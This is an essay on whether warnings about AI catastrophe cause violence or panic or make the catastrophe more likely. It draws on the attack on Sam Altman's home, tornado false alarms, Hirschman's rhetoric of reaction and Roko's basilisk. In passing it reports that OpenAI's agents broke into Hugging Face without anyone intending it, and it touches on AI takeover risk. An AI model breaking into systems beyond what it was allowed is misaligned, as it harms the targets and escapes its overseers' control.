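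The man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's CEO has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer said he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). In July a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

Abrams (2026) argues in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* that talk of an AI apocalypse contributes to anti-tech attacks. People who believe the end is near may take greater risks and feel that ordinary moral rules no longer apply. She compares them with followers of the Islamic State, which has used apocalyptic visions to justify its brutality. She also cites the Zizians, a small group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity. Abrams still wants AI companies to be open about the risks, but in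 sober, factual language.

The suspect's writings give her argument some support. The Decoder's *Molotov suspect who attacked Sam Altman's home* (2026) describes an essay he published about AI causing human extinction, in which he praised a warrior willing to kill for his ideas. In December he had posted on an online forum run by Pause AI, a group that protests against advanced AI, that it was "time to actually act". A moderator warned him that the forum would ban anyone who called for violence. If the allegations are true, warnings about AI probably influenced his choice of target.

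That doesn't show that he would have been peaceful without them, since someone with psychosis might have fixed on another enemy. Altman suspected a different cause, a recent magazine profile that criticized him. In a blog post quoted in Metro Weekly's *Sam Altman’s Home Firebombed, Then Shot At Days Later* (2026), he called much of the criticism of his industry sincere and valid but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

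People easily see patterns in a few cases. Two days after the fire, police arrested two people on suspicion of firing a gun from a car outside Altman's house. Police later released both, and prosecutors had charged neither when *Metro Weekly* published its report. Someone counting attacks on AI leaders might include this one, although nobody has shown that it was related to AI. Even genuine attacks can cluster by chance. If they happened at random and averaged one a year, about a quarter of years would have two or more.

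Abrams cites a poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. That is about 100 million adults, and hardly any of them attack anybody, so believing in an apocalypse is far from enough to make someone violent. But a small effect could matter if a message reaches many people. If a warning drove one reader in ten million to violence, 150 million readers would mean 15 attacks. No ordinary survey could detect an effect that small. An experiment the size of Hoes and Gilardi's would have about a 0.1% chance of including even one such person.

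A speaker who expects human extinction would mislead people by making it sound mild, but she can avoid treating executives as monsters and can say what lawful action might help. Someone who believes that everyone will die and that nothing lawful can prevent it may conclude that violence is the only option left, so naming a lawful remedy may discourage violence as well as despair.

Violence would also be a very poor way to prevent a catastrophe. If someone killed the head of an AI company, the company would appoint a replacement and its competitors would carry on. The killing would also make it easier for politicians to dismiss everyone who warns about AI as an extremist.

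### Crying wolf

Repeated warnings may also make people stop listening. At a *New York Times* conference in 2024, the columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing AI systems without the world ending. Critics could fairly ask him which prediction had failed, but some alarms have later looked exaggerated. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its model GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to produce spam and fake news. It released the full model that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

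Research on storms suggests that false alarms sometimes lead to more deaths. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter estimated that an American tornado would kill between 12% and 29% more people where the false-alarm rate had been one standard deviation higher. But Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, who studied two hurricanes that threatened the Carolinas in 1996, found that an unnecessary evacuation for the first had little effect on whether people left for the second. Perhaps people forgave the forecasters because they could see that the storm was real and had gone elsewhere. The public would find it much harder to see how close an AI system came to causing a disaster.

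A false alarm about AI could therefore make later warnings less useful. In the earlier example, Ruth's warning lowered the risk by one percentage point. If previous alarms had halved her chance of persuading anyone, the same warning would lower the risk by only a quarter of a point.

The best reply to Roose is that most prominent warnings were about future systems. In 2023 Hinton expected AI to become smarter than people in five to 20 years, so nobody can say he was wrong before 2043. The statement on extinction that hundreds of researchers and executives signed the same year gave no date. Some campaigners did ask for strict rules on models that turned out to be harmless, but they could want rules as a precaution without expecting those models to cause a disaster. Other warnings may look false only because people acted on them and prevented the harm.

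There is little sign that the public has stopped listening to warnings about AI. Trippenbach and colleagues report that concern about losing control of AI stayed at around 60% in the years after ChatGPT appeared, although some polls suggested that concern about AI's harms in general had fallen.

The reply is a weaker defence of warnings that give no date, because nobody can ever show that they were wrong. Listeners therefore can't tell a careful forecaster from someone who is always alarmed. Ruth can't offer a test for human extinction the way OpenAI could for Astra's hacking ability. But she could predict what AI systems will be able to do in two years if she is right, and admit that her prediction failed if they can't do it.

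## Calling a scenario impossible and its description dangerous

Suppose Tom tells Ruth that her extinction scenario cannot happen, and then asks her to stop describing it in case somebody makes it come true. He has made three claims:

1. The scenario cannot happen.
2. Describing it is dangerous.
3. The danger is that the scenario becomes more likely.

If "cannot happen" means strict impossibility, Tom has contradicted himself. A strictly impossible scenario has a chance of zero, whatever Ruth says. But if her speaking makes the scenario more likely, its chance after she speaks must be higher than if she had kept quiet, and therefore above zero.

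Tom can't reconcile his two claims by saying that the scenario was impossible until Ruth described it. Even if the chance is zero while everyone keeps quiet and 2% once somebody describes the scenario, people can describe it, so it was possible all along.

The conflict is between claims 1 and 3. Claim 2 is compatible with claim 1, because describing something that won't happen can still do harm. Falsely shouting "fire" in a crowded theatre, for example, may cause a fatal crush.

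Tom's contradiction shows that at least one of his claims is false, but not which one. Either the scenario is possible, or he is wrong to fear that Ruth will bring it about. The contradiction is no evidence that AI will kill everyone.

### What Tom might mean

Tom may be worried about a different harm, such as panic, bad laws or violence. If so, he gives up claim 3, and with it any argument that silence would make the catastrophe less likely. He then needs evidence that warnings cause the harm he names, just as Hoes and Gilardi looked for evidence that warnings cause distraction.

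Claim 1 still matters to his advice. If the chance of extinction is zero, Ruth's warning can't reduce it, and even a little panic is reason enough for her to keep quiet. But suppose the chance is 1 in 1,000 and her warning would reduce it by a hundredth of its size. That would save 80,000 lives on average, and the panic would have to be very bad to outweigh them.

Or Tom may mean that the scenario cannot happen unless somebody tries to bring it about. That makes good sense for an AI-backed dictatorship, since somebody has to want one, and Ruth's description might give that person the idea. But then Tom can no longer call the scenario impossible as a reason to do nothing. If one person in 100 million would try it, there are about 80 such people in the world, and somebody should find out whether any of them is in a position to succeed.

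This reading fits the extinction scenario poorly, because hardly anyone wants extinction. Relevant evidence would be AI systems doing serious harm that nobody intended. This has already happened on a small scale, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face although nobody at OpenAI wanted them to.

People also say "impossible" when they mean very unlikely. Suppose Tom puts the chance of extinction at one in a million and thinks Ruth's story would raise it to two in a million. His position is consistent, and by his figures her story would cause 8,000 deaths on average. But a precaution that removed the original risk would prevent just as many. If he thinks that risk is too small to bother preventing, he should think the same of the equal risk Ruth's story adds. He can fairly reply that most precautions take more money and effort than silence, but then he ought to support the ones that take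 little.

It is hard to test whether a chance is one in a million or one in a hundred. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes one attempt, involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. AI systems forecast the chance that AI will cause disasters of various sizes, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to the death of a tenth of the world's population. People will be able to check the forecasts of smaller disasters, which may suggest how far to trust the forecasts of larger ones. So far the systems put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. These are only upper limits, but it would be wrong to call a disaster impossible if its chance were close to either one.

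Tom might also be hedging. He is sure that the scenario cannot happen, but if he is wrong, he thinks, silence is safer. This gives up certainty, and it is weaker than it sounds. Let c be the chance that he is wrong. Using the earlier formula for a single warning, the risk is

c × b if Ruth keeps quiet, and c × (b(1 − qr) + e) if she speaks.

Tom's confidence doesn't affect which risk is larger, because c multiplies both. To compare them, he has to imagine that he is wrong and ask what a warning would do in a world where AI really could kill everyone. Precautions might help a great deal in that world. With the illustrative numbers used before, someone who is 99% sure that the catastrophe is impossible should put the risk at 0.1% if Ruth keeps quiet and 0.09% if she speaks, so the remaining 1% chance that it is possible would be a reason for her to speak. Tom's confidence matters only when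 he weighs her warning against other harms, because it shrinks the expected benefit of the warning without reducing the panic.

Finally, the claims may come from different people. Tom says the scenario is impossible, Ines says that describing it makes it more likely, and a listener who thinks of both as "the sceptics" hears a contradiction. Neither has to withdraw a claim, though the listener can't agree with both. To show that someone is inconsistent, a critic needs to find one person who makes both claims about the same scenario and means "impossible" strictly.

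### Hirschman and the borrowed kettle

The economist Albert Hirschman found a similar pair of arguments in two centuries of opposition to political reform. He described them in a lecture, *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988), and then in his book *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991). He thought opponents of a reform seldom attack its aim, because most people approve of that aim. Instead they argue that the reform will change nothing that matters (the futility thesis), produce the opposite of what its supporters want (the perversity thesis), or endanger something people have already won (the jeopardy thesis).

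All three theses appear in the dispute about AI. The futility thesis is that warning people is pointless because catastrophe is impossible, and the perversity thesis is that the warning brings catastrophe closer. Critics who fear that talk of extinction will weaken the push for rules against present harms are using the jeopardy thesis.

Hirschman remarked that it is difficult to argue both that a reform will badly backfire and that it will have no effect, so "the two arguments are generally made by different critics". One of his examples was welfare. A review of his book in Chronicles explains that benefits can lead poor people into bad decisions only if the money reaches them, whereas according to the futility argument it goes to somebody else. The reviewer doubted that these arguments conflict in practice. He has a point, because some of the money could go to others and the rest could do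 harm. Similarly, a warning about AI might have no effect on nine laboratories and make a tenth one race. But a critic who says this is claiming that the warning does harm overall, and has dropped the claim that it does nothing. Claims 1 and 3 can't be reconciled in this way, because a strictly impossible catastrophe can't become more likely.

Naming an objection doesn't refute it. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) found that evidence sometimes supports these objections to reform, but that they are often speculative. Hirschman gave an example of such speculation in The American Prospect. When American reformers proposed taking child support directly out of absent fathers' wages, somebody circulated a memo listing what might go wrong. The fathers might take jobs off the books, press women to have abortions, or move to another state under a new name. Hirschman thought it was sensible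 to consider these possibilities, but being able to imagine a bad reaction is very little evidence of how common it will be. Ines can also think of many ways Ruth's story might backfire, but she still has to show that they are likely enough to outweigh the good it might do.

Hirschman did think that gloomy predictions could help bring about what they predicted. From the late nineteenth century, many European writers disparaged the masses and warned of the dangers of democracy. He said it was easy, with hindsight, to argue that these writers shared responsibility for democracy's collapse in Italy and Germany between the wars. That would support Ines, though a democracy, like a bank, depends on public confidence far more than an AI system does.

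Sigmund Freud told the best-known story about incompatible excuses in *The Interpretation of Dreams* (1900). A man's neighbour accuses him of returning a borrowed kettle with a hole in it. The man answers that he returned it undamaged, that it already had the hole when he borrowed it, and that he never borrowed it. Any of these would clear him, but no two can be true together. Freud thought of the story because he had dreamt of several excuses for a patient's continuing pain, and noticed that they all cleared him but contradicted one another.

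Piling up excuses isn't always dishonest. Lawyers often argue that their client wasn't there and that, if he was, he acted in self-defence. If a judge gave each of the kettle man's three excuses a 20% chance of being true, she should think it 60% likely that one of them clears him. His excuses are suspicious because he must know whether he borrowed the kettle. Nobody knows in that way whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so it is less suspicious for Tom to say that it can't happen and that, even if it could, Ruth's story would make it worse.

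But then he must treat the second claim as a fallback and accept that he may be wrong about the first. He would be like the man with the kettle if he said "impossible" whenever someone asked him to pay for a precaution, and "dangerous" whenever Ruth began to speak. A good test would be to offer him a cheap precaution. If he really fears that the scenario could become more likely, he should be willing to pay for it.

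### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a user called Roko published a thought experiment on LessWrong, the web forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. He suggested that a future superintelligence, even a well-meaning one, might punish people who had known about the danger of human extinction but had not given all their spare money to preventing it. The prospect of punishment would make people give more, which would help create the well-meaning AI. Roko thought the AI would especially target people who had considered this argument. Readers named the idea after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because learning of the idea was supposed to put a person at risk.

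The obvious objection is that the threat would be empty, because once the AI exists, people have either given their money or not, and punishing them would only waste resources. Roko tried to answer this objection with Yudkowsky's theory of how rational agents should choose.

LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk* explains the theory with a game for two players. If both cooperate, each gets $10. If both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, he gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays better whatever the other player does, so the standard theory recommends it. But someone who plays against an exact copy of herself knows that the copy will choose as she does, so she should cooperate and get $10 instead of $1. Yudkowsky extended this reasoning to agents who know enough about each other's thinking, even if they live at different times. Roko argued that if a person today could predict exactly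 how a future AI would reason, the AI's choice to punish and the person's choice to obey might be linked in the same way, which would give the AI a reason to carry out its threat.

On this argument, thinking about the AI in enough detail gives it a motive, so claim 3 is part of the idea. Yudkowsky angrily called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject from the forum for several years. He later said he had never thought Roko was right. This looks like a clear case of calling a scenario impossible and its description dangerous.

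In his 2010 comment, which LessWrong quotes, Yudkowsky gave two reasons for the ban. He did not want the post to "give people horrible nightmares" or to give distant superintelligences a motive to carry out blackmail. The second reason is claim 3. The nightmares are a different harm, and a real one, because Roko had mentioned that somebody at Yudkowsky's institute was having them.

In 2014 Yudkowsky wrote on Reddit that, as far as he knew, "Roko's Basilisk does not work". He argued that an AI would rather have people believe its threat than use resources to carry it out, and he thought nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to set themselves up for such blackmail even if they tried. He had deleted Roko's post because he feared that "some unknown variant of it might" be a real hazard. Roko's idea seemed to him close to a large class of others that could harm the people who thought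 about them and couldn't benefit anyone.

So Yudkowsky was calling one scenario unsound while worrying about related ones. Similarly, a locksmith might take down a leaflet that describes a faulty way of picking a common lock, because a reader could find the mistake and correct it. Yudkowsky's position is consistent as long as he doesn't claim that every version of the basilisk is impossible, and he doesn't. He chose his words carefully even about Roko's own version. The article *Roko's basilisk* on RationalWiki, a site that has been critical of the forum, quotes him as giving it "probability ~0", which means close to zero.

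The later explanation is tidier than the original comment. In 2010 Yudkowsky wrote that Roko had done something that "potentially gives superintelligences an increased motive to do extremely evil things". Readers could have taken that as fear of Roko's argument itself. But Yudkowsky was already uncertain, though he wrote very forcefully. In the same comment he doubted that people foolish enough to think about such blackmailers knew enough detail to be in danger, and he wasn't sure that he knew enough himself.

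*Slate* interpreted Yudkowsky differently in 2014, suggesting that thinking about the basilisk makes the blackmail more likely only for people who have committed themselves to his theory. The impossibility would then be conditional, as the threat could not work on anyone who would never give in to it. Yudkowsky thought sensible agents would ignore such threats, and a proof of this for the whole class of ideas would have removed his reason for silence. According to LessWrong, nobody has found such a proof.

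His weakest claim is that discussion had no benefit. If that were true, any added risk, however small, would justify a ban. But open discussion could have reassured the person with nightmares, since other users quickly rejected Roko's argument. The ban kept those users from saying so, and outsiders concluded that they believed it. Many retellings also turned the idea into an attempt to frighten people into giving money. But *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* points out that Roko was arguing that people should never build an AI of this kind.

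The same essay raises a good objection to how Yudkowsky acted. If he thought somebody might repair the argument, he shouldn't have drawn attention to it by shouting at Roko in public. If he never thought so, or later stopped thinking so, he had no good reason to keep the ban. This is easier to see in hindsight, and Yudkowsky has called removing the post a huge mistake. But the objection shows only that he handled the post badly, not that his beliefs were inconsistent.

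### What real critics have said

Critics of AI warnings in the autumn of 2026 sometimes sounded like Tom, but most were talking about a different harm.

Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, wants urgent laws on AI to deal with fraud, deepfakes and copyright violation. He thinks Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, but worries that claims about extinction obscure these problems. He also thinks such stories let companies off too lightly. For example, when OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, the press widely reported that it had "gone rogue", but Melanie Mitchell pointed out that engineers had turned off its usual safeguards and accidentally left it a route to the internet.

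None of this is claim 3. The headline of Ball's later article in *Prospect* flatly denies that AI will kill everyone, but in the article he objects to the framing. Someone could turn his complaint about responsibility into claim 3 by arguing that if talk of rogue machines makes the public blame the machine, companies have less reason to fix their security, and a worse accident becomes more likely. Ball doesn't make that argument about extinction, and anyone who did would have to admit that extinction is possible.

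Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, goes further in granting the danger in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. He thinks that warnings of extinction help to sell AI, whether or not the people giving them intend it, because a machine that could end civilisation would seem able to answer emails. But he does not deny the scenario. "The risks can be real", he writes, and a message can be both alarmist and an advertisement.

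Serazio's argument needs more evidence that fear sells. He has studied more than 70 television commercials for AI, but the themes he found include empowerment and efficiency, and the adverts he describes offer help with book clubs, fan letters and eulogies. Companies seem to prefer a gentler pitch when they pay for airtime. Investors may react differently from customers, and an experiment could test this by showing some of them a warning before asking how much they would invest. If warnings do bring in money, Ines could argue that they speed up the building of dangerous AI. That would be consistent with Serazio's view, because he hasn't said that the danger is imaginary.

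Harford also fears that AI is distracting people from nuclear war, financial collapse and pandemics, but when he asks whether robots will kill everyone, he answers that it is hard to say.

Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who has written a book on prediction, comes closest to claim 3. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the interviewer asked her whether forecasts of doom do more harm than good. She said yes, and that paying attention to them and panicking over them "does increase risk". Fear, she said, can paralyse people or make them willing to give more power to those who don't deserve it in return for a promise of safety.

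Véliz is sceptical about extinction but doesn't call it impossible. She thinks the truth is probably nearer to one study's estimate of a 0.38% chance, or about 1 in 260, that AI will cause it this century. So she can consistently say that panic makes extinction more likely. She may also have had a different risk in mind. If frightened voters gave a few technology companies control of AI, the result might be something like the lasting tyranny that other people warn about. Describing extinction would then have made a different catastrophe more likely, and even someone who thought extinction impossible could consistently say so. Researchers could test her claim by checking whether people who have just read a forecast of extinction become more willing to give companies or governments emergency powers.

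Christine Miao, an engineering consultant who calls herself an AI optimist, argues in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Doom* that the prophets of doom are wrong and that their story "becomes self-fulfilling". She doesn't make all three claims, though she seems to at first. She uses "doom" to mean machines replacing most workers, and she denies only that this is inevitable. She says that if leaders believe nobody can govern AI, they won't try. This is close to what Merton meant by a self-fulfilling prophecy.

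Among executives, Jensen Huang comes closest to calling an AI catastrophe both impossible and dangerous to describe. It would be unfair to accuse him of contradicting himself just because he gave a "0% chance" and also said that pessimism scares off investment that would make AI safer. If "safer" means fewer ordinary failures, he is talking about a different harm. If it means less likely to end the world, his remark requires only a chance above zero at some point after 2030, which his "0% chance" doesn't rule out.

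None of these critics makes all three claims about the same scenario. Someone online surely does, but the contradiction probably appears more often when a reader combines claims made by different people.

### The same test for people who warn

People who warn about AI can contradict themselves too. If everyone will die whatever anyone does, campaigning is as pointless as warning about an impossible catastrophe. In *Transcript*, a question-and-answer session with Yudkowsky, the interviewer Ryan Sean Adams brought up a line he attributed to someone who ran Yudkowsky's institute: "We've given up hope, but not the fight." He asked whether people could still fight after giving up hope.

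They can, in ways similar to those open to Tom. "Doomed" may mean very likely to die. Reducing the chance of extinction from 95% to 94% would save 80 million lives on average, which is worth fighting for even if the fight will probably fail. Campaigners may also have aims other than prevention, such as delaying extinction by a year, which would give eight billion people another year of life. Or the doom may be conditional. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts death only if somebody builds a superintelligence, so readers have a strong reason to prevent that. They lose that reason if they are also certain that a company will build one.

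Each of these speakers has to stop calling doom certain, and should do so openly. A speaker who calls doom certain to get attention and then asks for signatures is being inconsistent, because signatures can help only if doom is preventable. Listeners who believe it is certain have no reason to sign.

Hirschman thought reformers were prone to this kind of exaggeration. In The American Prospect he advised them to stop claiming that disaster would surely follow if people rejected their proposals, a habit he called "impending-disaster" blackmail. He wanted them to argue instead that a policy is right and just. This is good advice when the disaster is only a way of promoting a policy that people want for other reasons. It doesn't help Ruth much, because preventing the disaster is her reason for wanting the policy. But she can still follow its spirit by giving her real estimate and saying how unsure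 she is.

Hirschman also warned reformers against assuming that all good things go together. Some campaigners say that rules against AI's present harms will also reduce the danger of catastrophe. Independent audits may do both, but a copyright law would do nothing to stop an AI takeover, and efforts to prevent present harms and catastrophe sometimes compete for parliamentary time. Hirschman thought reformers who refuse to see such conflicts argue badly with their opponents and may come to resent anything that gets in their way.

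It would also be inconsistent for Ruth to complain that Tom's denials make catastrophe more likely by discouraging precautions, but dismiss Ines by saying that words are harmless. She could still argue that her own words do more good than harm, but she would need to compare the two. The AI Futures Project is consistent when it hopes that its story will influence readers and doubts that it will influence AI models, because those are different effects that require different evidence.

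People who warn may also demand openness from others while withholding details themselves. Ruth might insist that AI companies publish their safety tests but refuse to publish her own account of how a president could take control of military AI. This is consistent only if she lets the companies withhold dangerous details too. OpenAI could then report that Astra broke into a well-defended browser but keep the method secret until somebody had fixed the flaw.

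Secrecy also makes a warning, or a reassurance, harder to check. When Yudkowsky explained why the basilisk fails, he added that there were other obstacles he was not discussing, in case his reasoning had a flaw that somebody could exploit. Readers had little need of them, because the objections he published are strong. But if Ruth said she had a convincing argument that AI will kill everyone and that it was too dangerous to share, nobody would have any reason to believe her rather than Tom. She could still let Tom read it in confidence, and he could then tell the public whether he had changed his mind.
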